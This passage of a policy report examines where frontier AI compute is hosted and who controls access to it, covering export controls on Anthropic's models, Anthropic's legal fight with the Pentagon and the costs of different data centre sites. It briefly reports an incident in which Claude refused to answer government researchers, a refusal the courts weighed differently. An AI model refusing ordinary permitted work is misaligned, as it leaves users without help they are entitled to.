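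A test of democracy also seems unfair, because it is hardest on the people with the least influence over whether their country passes. If Washington refuses a Saudi site because of how the country is governed, some of the harm falls on a nurse in Riyadh who never chose her government and cannot vote it out.

But the nurse may not lose much. A finished data centre employs few people, and a state fund may collect the rent. She can still use Larkfield's model over the internet. If hosting the site gave Saudi Arabia a say in how Larkfield develops AI, the king's officials would exercise it, and she would have no more control over them than before.

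The objection is more convincing for poor democracies. Ghana holds competitive elections and has repeatedly changed its governing party, so it would do well on many versions of the test. It still has no frontier cluster, and passing the test would not bring one, because developers want far more electricity and capital than Ghana can offer. A values test therefore does little to explain why most of the world has so little compute, though it could make it harder for countries that fail to catch up.

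### Who has the compute, and who owns it

Lehdonvirta and colleagues measured this gap in October 2023 using the websites and customer pages of six large cloud companies: Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent. For each cloud region (a group of linked data centres in one area), they recorded which Nvidia AI chips a customer could rent. They found 187 regions in 39 countries, but only 101 regions, in 30 countries, offered such chips.

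Besides the United States and China, 15 countries offered chips good enough to train advanced models. The researchers called these countries the Compute North, and all but India were rich. Another 13, the Compute South, had only older chips, better suited to running finished models. The remaining countries, the Compute Desert, had no AI chips to rent. They included every low-income country, but also Norway, Finland and the UAE. The UAE had three cloud regions, but none offered AI chips.

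Lehdonvirta and colleagues expected that rich countries in the Desert could make up for this with money and diplomacy, but that poor ones would have few prospects of doing so. The UAE announced its 5-gigawatt campus nineteen months after the census.

The census counted regions that had AI chips, but not how many chips each region had. It found 27 such regions in China and 22 in the United States, although the United States had far more computing power. Only eight regions in the United States and one in the Netherlands offered the H100, the best chip at the time. The census also left out Google's own AI chips and companies' private clusters. The OECD's *The geography of AI compute* describes a working paper that builds on this method, and warns that the method shows which types of chip are available in a country but not how many.

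*AI Compute Sovereignty*, a 2025 follow-up by Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, added three European cloud companies and separated three questions: which country the data centres are in, which country's companies own them, and which country's companies supply the chips. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, the study found 132 cloud regions with AI chips in 33 countries. Nine of those countries could only run models. Brazil was the only South American country with any such regions, and South Africa was the only African one.

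Their figures for ownership differ greatly from their figures for location. The EU had 27 of the 132 regions, the United States 26 and China 22. But American companies ran 87, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded*. At most 26 of the American-run regions can be in the United States, so American companies must run at least 61 of the 106 regions elsewhere, or about 58%. This is consistent with Richardson and colleagues' finding that American companies operate about half of foreign data centres by value. ITPro adds that only the United States, China and a handful of European countries had AI regions run by their own companies, though the study did not count smaller local providers.

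Some users of compute need something much cheaper than a frontier cluster. The Decoder describes Kenyan startups that work at night because renting chips abroad costs less then. A giant training site outside Nairobi would not necessarily lower their costs.

### Who got the restricted models

The fairness objection is much weaker if developers can provide access to people anywhere. Claude Mythos Preview is a hard case for this argument. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 but withheld it from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Foreign governments wanted it to protect their own systems.

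Anthropic chose 12 technology companies, all headquartered in the United States, as its closest partners and gave about 40 other organisations access to its Mythos model, according to Antena 3's *Mythos, AI-ul capabil de atacuri cibernetice la scară largă*. Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model within days. Germany's cybersecurity agency was talking to Anthropic but had not tried it.

The more likely reason for the difference is that Britain had already set up a government institute to test frontier models, and Anthropic had worked with it before. The institute also reported in September 2026 that it had tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the model's cyber safeguards switched off. OpenAI gives Astra's full cyber features only to a small group. Hosting does not explain the difference, since Britain and Germany each had two cloud regions with AI chips in the 2023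 census.

Other countries had to ask for access to Mythos. Antena 3's *Băncile europene ar putea primi acces la Mythos* reports that Joachim Nagel, the president of Germany's central bank, wanted all institutions to get the model so that competition would be fair. The White House told Anthropic that it opposed the company's plan to give about 70 more organisations access, citing security and a shortage of compute, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*.

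On 2 June Anthropic nevertheless announced access for about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. They included Japan's government and several of its financial institutions, according to Jiji Press' *Japanese Govt, Banks among 150 Entities Newly Given Mythos Access*. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* states that the company chose the new partners because a successful attack on their software could be catastrophic, and for most of them could affect more than 100 million people.

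According to Mint's *Anthropic grants EU access to Mythos*, Anthropic told the European Commission that it needed the US government's permission to share Mythos, and EU officials then lobbied the administration. The EU had already gained access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Cyber in May. HWSW's *Az EU is hozzáférhet az Anthropic Mythoshoz* reported that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency in Athens, would be the first EU body to get Mythos.

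Anthropic considered how much harm an attack on the recipient would do, and the US government considered security. Hosting data centres was not among the stated grounds. Strategic alignment probably mattered too, since Britain, Japan and most EU members are American allies. If the White House was really worried about compute, a country with spare capacity could in principle have offered it in exchange for access, but the reported negotiations were about permission.

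### The order of 12 June

On 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department letter barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the company had to switch off both models for every customer, including Americans, to be sure of complying. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

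*Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ENISA lost its access, while two American companies, Cisco and Dragos, kept access to the older preview version. American organisations were also the first to regain access to Mythos 5. Two weeks after the order, the US government let Anthropic restore it to a group of them that run or defend critical infrastructure. The group included more than 100 organisations, according to a report cited in Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (2026).

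The fear that a foreign government will cut off remote access is therefore justified. But a local data centre would not have prevented the cutoff. The order depended on the user's nationality, so a French engineer would have lost access to Fable 5 even if it had run in Paris. If the French government had seized the machines in response, the weights on them would have been encrypted, and the seizure would have caused a dispute with Washington.

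The UAE was in no better position, even though it was already building Stargate UAE and had joined Pax Silica. In Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), Omran Sharaf, an Emirati assistant foreign minister, asked the United States to design controls on such technology with trusted partners instead of imposing them.

A country that fears losing access to foreign AI needs alternative suppliers more than it needs to host frontier development. A Brookings (2026) report on AI sovereignty recommends "managed interdependence", which includes finding more than one supplier and using technical standards that make switching easier. Companies saw a market for alternatives. *Asian AI startups launch Mythos-like models as Anthropic's export ban drags on* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sakana AI in Tokyo and 360 Security in Beijing launched models as alternatives to Anthropic's within about two weeks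 of the export order. The launches don't show that these models were as capable as Anthropic's.

Using several suppliers helps less if one government controls them all. The EU kept access to OpenAI's cyber model when it lost Anthropic's, but the US government could have restricted both. Adding a Chinese supplier would spread the risk without removing it, since both governments have shown that they can use other countries' dependence on their companies against them, according to *Weaponised interdependence in a bipolar world*. The safest kind of access is a copy of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and the developer can't take back. But the model may be less capable than the best closed ones, and the user needs enough chips to run it.

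### China's rival offer

On 16 July 2026, five weeks after the American order, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to set up the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). China had proposed it a year earlier (Gokce, 2026, *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*). The founders include Russia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan, Laos and Indonesia, and the headquarters will be in Shanghai. Xinhua, China's state news agency, quotes President Xi Jinping calling WAICO an answer to the Global South.

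Xi also announced 5,000 training and seminar places for people from developing countries, and cooperation on AI with the African Union, the Arab League and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, as InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026) reports.

WAICO offers governments a formal role and their citizens some training. Its published aims do not include guaranteeing members a quantity of chips, access to the best Chinese models or a vote on what Chinese developers build. Membership may therefore give Laos little more influence over frontier AI than it has now. It could still appeal to governments that no American-led group has invited, particularly as it doesn't require them to change how they govern. These countries probably get more usable access from Chinese companies' open-weight models, which they can download without joining WAICO.

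### Geneva and Cadarache

Governments have shared expensive technology before without each hosting it. In 1952, European governments were planning a joint laboratory for particle physics, now called CERN. That October, the laboratory's provisional council chose Geneva over sites near Copenhagen, Paris and Arnhem in the Netherlands. Geneva was central and already hosted international organisations, and Switzerland had stayed neutral in the war. The next year, voters in the canton backed the project by more than two to one.

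CERN's convention gives Switzerland very little extra as host. Members pay roughly in proportion to their national income, and each has one vote. The laboratory must publish its results and may not do military work. Swiss companies and workers gain from having it nearby, but a Norwegian physicist has the same claim to use the machines as a Swiss one. The founders chose a democratic host but did not require every member to be a democracy. Yugoslavia, a one-party state, was a founding member.

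The bargain over ITER, an experimental fusion reactor, was harder because the EU and Japan both badly wanted to host it. By December 2003 the six partners were deadlocked. China and Russia supported the EU's site at Cadarache in southern France, while the United States and South Korea supported Japan's at Rokkasho. Technical reviews had found both sites suitable, so better engineering data could not settle the choice.

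The partners chose Cadarache in June 2005, after the EU had agreed to compensate Japan.

- The EU would pay about half the construction cost, and Japan about a tenth, like the other partners.
- Japan would get about a fifth of the industrial contracts and staff posts, twice its share of the cost.
- Japan would nominate the first director-general.
- The EU and Japan would share the cost of about €680 million of other fusion research, much of it at facilities in Japan.

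All members are entitled to use the knowledge that ITER produces. Under the agreement, Japan could thus get most of the benefits it had wanted without hosting the reactor. Some of the compensation was also located in Japan, where France could not later block Japan's access to it.

A shared AI project could copy that feature. Suppose France hosted the training cluster and Japan received a guaranteed tenth of the computing time. A French government in a dispute with Japan could withhold that time. Japan's access would be more secure if it had its own inference cluster, a copy of each finished model and the keys to run it. But spies would then have another copy of the weights to steal, so the partners would have to weigh Japan's access against the risk of theft.

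ITER has moved more slowly. It now expects to begin research operations in 2034, 29 years after it chose its site, partly because its members insisted on making different parts of the machine. That arrangement would not suit AI chips, which lose most of their value in four years.

### Plans for a shared AI project

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that the United States and its allies work with companies to train frontier models jointly. They would concentrate the training at facilities with extensive security controls. Belfield expects frontier training runs to become too expensive for all but the richest companies and states. He argues that a joint project could be more legitimate and secure, and less prone to misuse, than one controlled by a single company or country.

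The project is one of four institutions in his plan. Another is an International AI Agency, modelled on the body that inspects nuclear sites. It would promote access and the sharing of benefits, and check how countries regulate frontier AI. Under a separate agreement, only countries with a certified system of regulation could import the most advanced chips. At each stage, countries that took part would be rewarded with access to chips.

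Under these proposals, membership in the training project would depend on strategic alignment, and security would determine what kind of site it uses. To import chips, a country would need regulation that passes inspection, which an autocracy could in principle provide. The chip agreement would therefore exclude fewer countries than a democracy test, but poor countries would still have to afford the chips. Belfield accepts that building these institutions may take years or decades.

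William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation, suggest a more commercial model in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). The United States and ten other countries founded Intelsat in 1964 to build and own a satellite communications network. Votes were proportional to investment, and the American share began at 61%. Membership passed 80 countries within a decade, and a new agreement capped any one member's votes at 40%. MacAskill and Hadshar take this as evidence that governments can jointly build a technology of great commercial and strategic value, and that both the United States and its allies can gain more this way than if the United States acted alone.

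For Larkfield's customers in Paris, this would be an improvement on June 2026, because France would own part of the project and vote on its rules. But the United States would probably not join without a large share of the votes, and with a majority it could still outvote everyone else.

Intelsat's founders also avoided much of the problem of choosing a host, because satellites orbit outside any country's territory and members could build their own ground stations to use them. An AI cluster has to be in some country, so an AI project that copied Intelsat's voting rules would also need an agreement about where to build, perhaps with training in the United States and inference clusters in other member countries.

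### The case for a neutral host

A neutral country might seem a better place for a shared cluster, as Switzerland was for CERN. If the United States and China ever built or inspected an AI system together, neither would want it on the other's territory. Switzerland has independent courts and competitive elections, so it would pass a democracy test. It belongs to no military alliance, which counts against it in a test of strategic alignment but would be an advantage for hosting a shared cluster.

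CERN is a weak precedent for this because it publishes its results and has few secrets worth stealing. Model weights would attract every major intelligence service. Foreign intelligence services have also exploited trust in Switzerland before. From 1970, the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold rigged cipher machines to governments around the world. Many buyers had trusted the company partly because it was Swiss. In 2020, a Swiss parliamentary inquiry found that Swiss intelligence had known of the two agencies' role since 1993.

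A neutral site does not guarantee access either, because the project's members decide who may use it. CERN ended its cooperation agreement with Russia in November 2024 because of the war in Ukraine, and most researchers from Russian institutions had to leave. Equipment suppliers also have power over the site. The Diffusion Rule put Switzerland in Tier 2, so the country, though a neutral democracy, would have needed US government approval to buy enough American chips for a frontier cluster.

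Electricity is another limit. A 1-gigawatt site running all year would use about 15% as much electricity as Switzerland does now. A neutral country could more easily host something small, such as an inspection agency. The International Atomic Energy Agency has been based in Vienna, the capital of neutral Austria, since the 1950s, although most of the reactors it inspects are in other countries. In a shared AI project, a neutral country could also hold one of several keys that the members needed to run the model, while the cluster was somewhere with more electricity and better air defences.

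## When a trusted country stops being reliable

A country that passes every test when Larkfield signs a lease may fail one before the lease ends. A data centre building can last for decades, but an election or a single order can change government policy in a day. The criteria for host and home countries therefore need to include reliability over time, which is the chance that a country will keep to the laws, permissions and promises a project depends on for as long as the project needs them.

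Small yearly risks add up. Suppose, as an invented figure, that a country has a 3% chance each year of a change serious enough to stop Larkfield's work there. Over the four years that one set of chips lasts, the chance of at least one such change is

1 − 0.97^4 ≈ 11%

and over ten years it is

1 − 0.97^10 ≈ 26%

A company might reasonably trust a country with one generation of chips but hesitate to commit to it for ten years. The risk is that courts and rights erode, a government suddenly reverses a policy, or a developer's own government coerces it.

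### Erosion and reversal

A country's reliability usually erodes over years. After Poland's Law and Justice party won the October 2015 election, parliament appointed judges to three Constitutional Tribunal seats that the previous parliament had already lawfully filled. Xero Flor, a turf grower, had asked the tribunal to review a rule that limited its compensation for damage by wild boar and deer. One of the three judges sat on the panel that ended the case in 2017. In May 2021 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that this had denied the company a hearing before a lawful tribunal. Xero Flor had no part in the political fight over the judges, and Larkfield might also come before unlawfully appointed judges without having been involved in such a fight.

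A country with excellent courts can still reverse its policy suddenly. In late 2010 Germany extended the working lives of its nuclear reactors. Three days after the Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011, Chancellor Angela Merkel suspended the extension, and by August eight of the country's 17 reactors had closed for good. The Constitutional Court ruled in December 2016 that the owners deserved some compensation, and in 2021 the government agreed to pay about €2.4 billion, but the reactors stayed closed. Governance indices can pick up a decline like Poland's, but they would not have predicted Germany's reversal.

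### How Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

A home government can also pressure a single company, wherever that company builds. Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) is the clearest case among frontier developers. Most of the history in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) is undisputed.

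American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's model, since 2024. In autumn 2025 the defence department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two conditions: the military could not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. These conditions were only contractual promises, which Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing, and it couldn't see what the military typed into Claude.

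On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the company's conditions. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would let him exclude it from military contracts. He also warned that he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to do so. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused publicly on 26 February. He had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

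The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments such as War six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred every company that does business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March, relying on two laws.

The ban on commercial activity was the most dangerous part. *Pentagon's Anthropic Designation Won't Survive First Contact with Legal System* (Endrias and Rozenshtein, 2026) points out that Amazon and Google are both military contractors and both supply Anthropic's computing power. If Larkfield faced the same ban, its American cloud company would have to choose between Larkfield and the Pentagon. The clusters near Paris and Abu Dhabi could shut down even though neither host had done anything wrong.

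### Military judgement or retaliation?

The government argues that elected leaders command the armed forces, that the law sets the limits, and that a supplier should not add its own. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". His under secretary, Emil Michael, told the California court that Anthropic's leaders had expected the department to phone them in real time for any exception to the two conditions. A commander can hardly wait for a company's approval in the middle of an operation.

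Some critics of the designation accept part of this argument. Endrias and Rozenshtein agree that a supplier able to restrict its product during an operation could be a real weakness. Kat Duffy, in *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, thinks Congress should set the legal limits on AI in war and surveillance, rather than a company's terms of service. Anthropic answered that existing law did not account for what AI makes possible in surveillance, so a use could be lawful and still dangerous. It also thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing.

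The critics' main objection is to the penalty. The department could simply have bought AI from someone else. They see the designation as retaliation, and the government's own conduct gives them good evidence:

- Days before calling Anthropic a threat to national security, Hegseth had threatened to treat its product as essential to national security.
- Michael's four-page memorandum justifying the designation is dated 2 March, three days after Hegseth announced it.
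- On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement.
- In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model.

OpenAI's new contract with the Pentagon is harder to interpret. OpenAI announced it within a day of the designation and said it included limits much like Anthropic's. If the limits are comparable, the government punished one company for terms it accepted from another. But Endrias and Rozenshtein note that the published wording may amount to little more than "all lawful use".

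The evidence of retaliation is strongest for the government-wide order and the ban on commercial activity, which went far beyond any problem with Claude in military systems. It is weaker for excluding Claude from those systems, which the military might well have done without wanting to punish Anthropic.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the laws involved have to be challenged in different courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures within weeks and in August ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled against Anthropic in September. The table draws on the California order and on two summaries of the appeals ruling by lawyers, Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) and Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies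 Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A military procurement law | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Hostile intent needed? | Yes | No (the dissenting judge disagreed) |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
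| Failure to give Anthropic a hearing first | Violated its constitutional rights | A harmless error |
| Result | Permanent injunction for Anthropic, August 2026 | Designation upheld 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

The D.C. Circuit relied partly on an incident in which Claude had refused to answer researchers at a government agency, and its ruling makes the incident look like a serious warning. Judge Lin's ruling makes it look like a minor technical matter. In that account, the agency was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem.

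The government therefore cannot enforce the ban on commercial activity, but the military can still exclude Claude from its own contracts. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that 17 former officials supported the request and called the process a sham. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed it on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no broadly significant legal questions. The request was still pending two days later, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably grant it.

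### Did the rule of law work?

Anthropic sued the US government and won on a matter the president cared about, and the government obeyed the California court's first injunction for more than five months. In China, by contrast, the authorities halted Ant Group's share sale days after its founder, Jack Ma, publicly criticised financial regulators in October 2020. The sale would have been the largest in history. Ant apologised to investors and promised to cooperate.

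But Anthropic's protection was incomplete, because in April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation while it heard the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military's AI supply during a war. Courts defer to governments most on national security, and governments increasingly treat frontier AI as a national security matter.

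The courts were also slow. The Supreme Court ruled against Truman's seizure of the steel mills in under two months, while Anthropic's dispute was still open after almost nine months. Duffy reports that several defence contractors began switching suppliers within days of the designation, before any judge had ruled.

Even good lawyers could not predict the result. Endrias and Rozenshtein wrote on 2 March that the designation would not survive a legal challenge, and so far they have been right about one law and wrong about the other. (Rozenshtein later filed a brief supporting Anthropic.) Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) observes that the government needed only one win to create risks for Anthropic and its customers. A developer that relies on a country's courts should therefore check how many laws the government could use against it.

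### The reaction abroad

The Anthropic-Pentagon dispute strengthened an existing argument in Europe for depending less on American technology. Ball (2026), in *Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute Reverberates in European Capitals*, quotes Marc De Vos of Itinera, a Brussels think tank, who thought it put "a very stark light on technological dependency". Elke Schwarz, a political theorist in London, told Ball that European governments might push for international rules on military AI, or might just buy American models because none of them wanted to fall behind.

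After the order of June 2026 cut off Anthropic's foreign users, French politicians as far apart as Gabriel Attal and Jordan Bardella called for AI sovereignty, according to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026). Fortune's *Anthropic shutdown sparks global scramble for sovereign AI* (2026) reports that Germany, France and the Netherlands had already moved Microsoft off public-sector infrastructure, and that tariffs and American demands for Greenland had added to distrust of the United States.

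The British government tried to attract Anthropic during the same period, and the company advertised data centre jobs in London and Sydney. Anthropic had been in London since 2023 and needed more computing power anyway, so it had reasons to hire in both cities regardless of the dispute.

### What a developer could take with it

Some Europeans suggested that Anthropic move to Europe. Anton Leicht's *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?*, written days after the designation, argues that this misunderstands what a frontier developer is. A developer's staff might be happy in Paris, but the company can't compete without enormous amounts of compute. Amazon alone was providing Anthropic with around a million chips, while all of Europe's public AI supercomputers had about 57,000. Europe's planned gigafactories would not open before 2028.

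*Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, examines how the US government could stop a company from leaving. It identifies two main powers that the president can use without a new vote in Congress. He can tighten export controls, and he can declare an emergency and then block transactions with foreigners under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. The table applies both analyses to Larkfield.

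| What Larkfield would move | How easily | What Washington could do |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Individuals can resign and emigrate, and most researchers are already in London | Little, but what people remember is probably not enough to compete |
| Incorporation | Possible on paper | Treat Larkfield as a foreign company and restrict its access to American chips and clouds |
| Chips | Almost impossible, since the American cloud company owns them | Refuse export licences, which a company needs even to move its own controlled chips |
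| Model weights | Easy to copy | Forbid the transfer and prosecute managers |
| Capital | Hard to replace on the same scale | Freeze accounts and put pressure on any foreign bank that does business in the United States |

Larkfield already has model weights in two foreign countries, but on machines that an American company controls. Larkfield could in theory leave the United States and keep renting those machines, but Leicht expects the government to cut off that access too. Cutting it off might be harder than he suggests, because Congress has not passed the bill that would give the Commerce Department explicit power over remote access.

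No frontier developer has tried to leave, so no court has tested the legal obstacles to relocating, but they are serious enough that a threat to relocate would probably be a bluff. Leicht warns that a public invitation from Europe could hurt Anthropic, because the company would have to reject it loudly to avoid more punishment.

Leicht prefers a gradual approach in which American developers put a sizeable minority of their computing power and business in allied democracies. Redwood Research expects Washington to resist gradual moves as well. Leicht thinks Washington might accept them if allies presented the plan as buying American. The Abu Dhabi campus is some evidence for his view, since the Trump administration promoted it while American companies kept control of most of the chips.

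### The threat of 20 November

Trump's remarks then gave some support to Redwood Research's view. *Trump floats taxing U.S. companies constructing data centers overseas* (Bragg, 2026) reports that on 20 November 2026 he said he would block American companies from building data centres abroad or charge them a "tremendous tax". He named a project in Finland, a NATO member that had been in the Diffusion Rule's top tier. He gave no rate, legal basis or starting date, and admitted that he had not yet discussed it with his own officials.

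The tax would be hard to impose without Congress, which holds the power to tax. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency powers law did not allow the president to impose tariffs, and a tax on foreign data centres would probably meet the same objection. Blocking the sites would be easier, because most need American chips and the president can tighten export controls.

A developer may be unable to avoid the problem by building at home. Bragg reports that voters favoured limits on data centres in 52 of 53 American ballot measures up to November 2026. If Trump carried out the threat, Larkfield could lose permission to expand in Paris while an American county refused it a replacement site.

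The threat may affect decisions even if it is never carried out. A bank asked to finance a Finnish data centre for ten years now has to consider a tax of unknown size. Finland's courts and elections can't reduce that risk, because it comes from the developer's home country.

### What allies and developers can do

| Measure | What it helps against | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Build in several countries | Erosion or reversal in one host | Spare capacity and more copies of the weights to protect |
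| Sign shorter leases | Slow erosion | Higher rent, and less reason for the host to invest in power lines |
| Agree on compensation and outside arbitration | Reversal by the host | Legal fees, and a payment that may come years too late |
| Use cloud companies from more than one country | Coercion by one government | Fewer chips to choose from, and engineering work to switch |
| Keep a backup model from another supplier | Loss of access for users | A less capable model and the chips to run it |

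Building in several countries changes the kind of loss more than it removes the risk. Take two host countries that each have the 26% chance of failure over ten years, and assume that the risks are independent. The chance that at least one fails is

1 − (0.74 × 0.74) ≈ 45%

but the chance that both fail is only

0.26 × 0.26 ≈ 7%

With two sites, Larkfield would be more likely to lose one but much less likely to lose both. If both depend on American chips and an American cloud company, however, the risks are not independent, because one order from the US government could stop both sites.

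Leicht proposes that allies attract developers with government contracts, money from pension and sovereign wealth funds, faster permits, lower corporate taxes, and exemptions from copyright and data-protection rules. The tax cuts would reduce allies' revenue, and the exemptions would weaken some of the legal protections that a shared-values test is supposed to reward. Photographers and other copyright holders could reasonably object to losing rights so that their country can host a data centre.

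Leicht thinks a host country could enforce its contracts for access to AI by threatening to shut down the local site if the developer broke its promises. That would make access more reliable for the host's citizens but give the developer another government to fear. Leicht answers that any government can shut down a site on its territory, so a developer is safer if its sites are spread across countries and no single government can shut them all down.

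None of these measures protects an American developer very well against the US government. Duffy wants Congress to make clear that officials cannot use laws meant for foreign adversaries to punish American companies. The military could then lose a quick way to exclude a supplier it considers unreliable, although it could still refuse to renew the supplier's contract.

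## Combining the criteria into a decision

Larkfield has outgrown its training site near Abu Dhabi and has offers for two new sites, one beside the existing building and one in the north of England. Britain has a much better record on courts and civil liberties, but the Emirati site would open about a year sooner. How much Britain's record should count depends on the role shared values play in the decision.

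### Four roles for shared values

- **A minimum.** Every host must pass, and no other advantage makes up for a failure.
- **One factor among several.** A good record earns points, but speed or cheap power can outweigh it.
- **A stand-in.** The record is evidence about something harder to observe, such as whether officials will seize the machines in 2031.
- **A tie-breaker.** Values count only between hosts that are otherwise equal.

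The table applies each role to Larkfield's two offers. It uses the Freedom House totals for values (92 for the UK and 18 for the UAE) and invented marks for speed (40 for the UK and 90 for the UAE).

| Role | Example of a rule | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | At least 60 points from Freedom House | UK |
| One factor | Values count for 30%, speed for 70% | UAE, by 68 points to 56 |
| Stand-in | Avoid the host whose record suggests a higher risk of seizure | UK, until better evidence arrives |
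| Tie-breaker | Take the faster site, and look at values only if the two are equally fast | UAE |

A minimum requirement is defensible when it guards against severe and irreversible harm. For example, cheap electricity does not compensate for stolen model weights. The requirement should be as specific as possible. "Courts can order officials out of the building, and officials obey" is a better rule than a minimum score, because a country with 59 points is hardly different from one with 61. Someone who thinks enriching an autocracy is wrong in itself can also defend a minimum requirement, whatever the risk to the site.

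Weighing values against other factors suits harms that money can repair, such as a few days without service, but the weights are hard to choose. In the example, the UK wins if values count for more than about 40% of the total. No evidence shows that 30% is right and 45% is wrong, so an official who already wants the Emirati site can choose a weight that makes it win.

The democracy score is a useful proxy early on, before anyone has examined the hosts closely. An employer may use a degree to guess whether an applicant can do a job, but after two years of seeing the person's work, the degree adds almost nothing. Similarly, once Larkfield knows how a host's courts have treated companies, who holds the passwords and what the lease allows, it should rely on those facts and stop counting the score, because otherwise it counts the same courts twice. It should still give the score some weight in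 predicting how a host would behave in a future crisis, since nobody can inspect that in advance.

The tie-breaker matters because rough estimates produce many ties. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a typical large data centre takes 22 months to start running in the UAE and 24 in the United States, but they have only moderate-to-low confidence in their figures for countries other than the United States. The two-month gap is well within that uncertainty, so a developer could reasonably treat the two countries as equally fast and choose between them based on values. The 12-month gap between the UAE and the UK is harder to dismiss as error.

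### What a year's delay costs

Those estimates come from a financial model of what a developer gives up by being selective. Phillips-Robins and colleagues placed the same hypothetical 100-megawatt data centre, with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, in ten countries: Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea, the UAE, the UK and the United States.

For each country they estimated construction costs, running costs, taxes and income over twelve years. They assumed that the owner could initially rent out a Blackwell GB200 for $10 an hour, and that customers would use 70% of the available hours. For the site's value after year twelve, they added eight times its average yearly earnings before interest, tax and depreciation. They discounted everything by about 6% a year after inflation, because money that arrives later is worth less. They did this once for a site that waits for a grid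 connection and once for a site that starts on its own gas turbines, and averaged the results.

The American site is worth roughly $10 billion by this method. The table shows how much of that value the owner would lose if one thing changed.

| Change to the American site | Loss in value |
|---|---|
| Opens 18 months late | $877 million |
| Opens a year late | $543 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
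| Loses typical state tax incentives | $338 million |
| Pays moderate tariffs on servers | $172 million |
| Needs the extra cooling of a hot climate | $60 million |

Time to power, the time from a data centre's approval to its first running chips, matters most because a late site loses the income from its first months. Cheap land and labour matter little, since chips and other computing equipment make up 70 to 80% of the construction budget and cost about the same everywhere.

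The UK takes an estimated 34 months, South Korea 40 and Germany 42. The UAE ranks first overall, with a site worth 3.5% more than the American one. These estimates leave out the war with Iran. If the war delayed an Emirati site by six months, raised some construction costs by 10% and added a modest insurance premium, the site would be worth 1.7% less than the American one. With a year's delay and higher costs, it would be worth 7.8% less and the UAE would fall to sixth place.

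The method has several limits.

- The clock starts at approval, so the estimates leave out early planning and permits. They also assume a welcoming location, such as Texas rather than Massachusetts.
- The Emirati estimate depends heavily on a single project, Stargate UAE, and the one for India's grid mostly on two projects by one company.
- The site earns the same income in every country, although cloud prices for an older generation of chips were 23% higher in South Korea.
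- A 100-megawatt site is about a tenth of the size of the largest clusters. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect similar percentages for larger sites, because most costs rise with the number of chips.
- Rental prices do not capture what a developer gains by finishing a model before its rivals.

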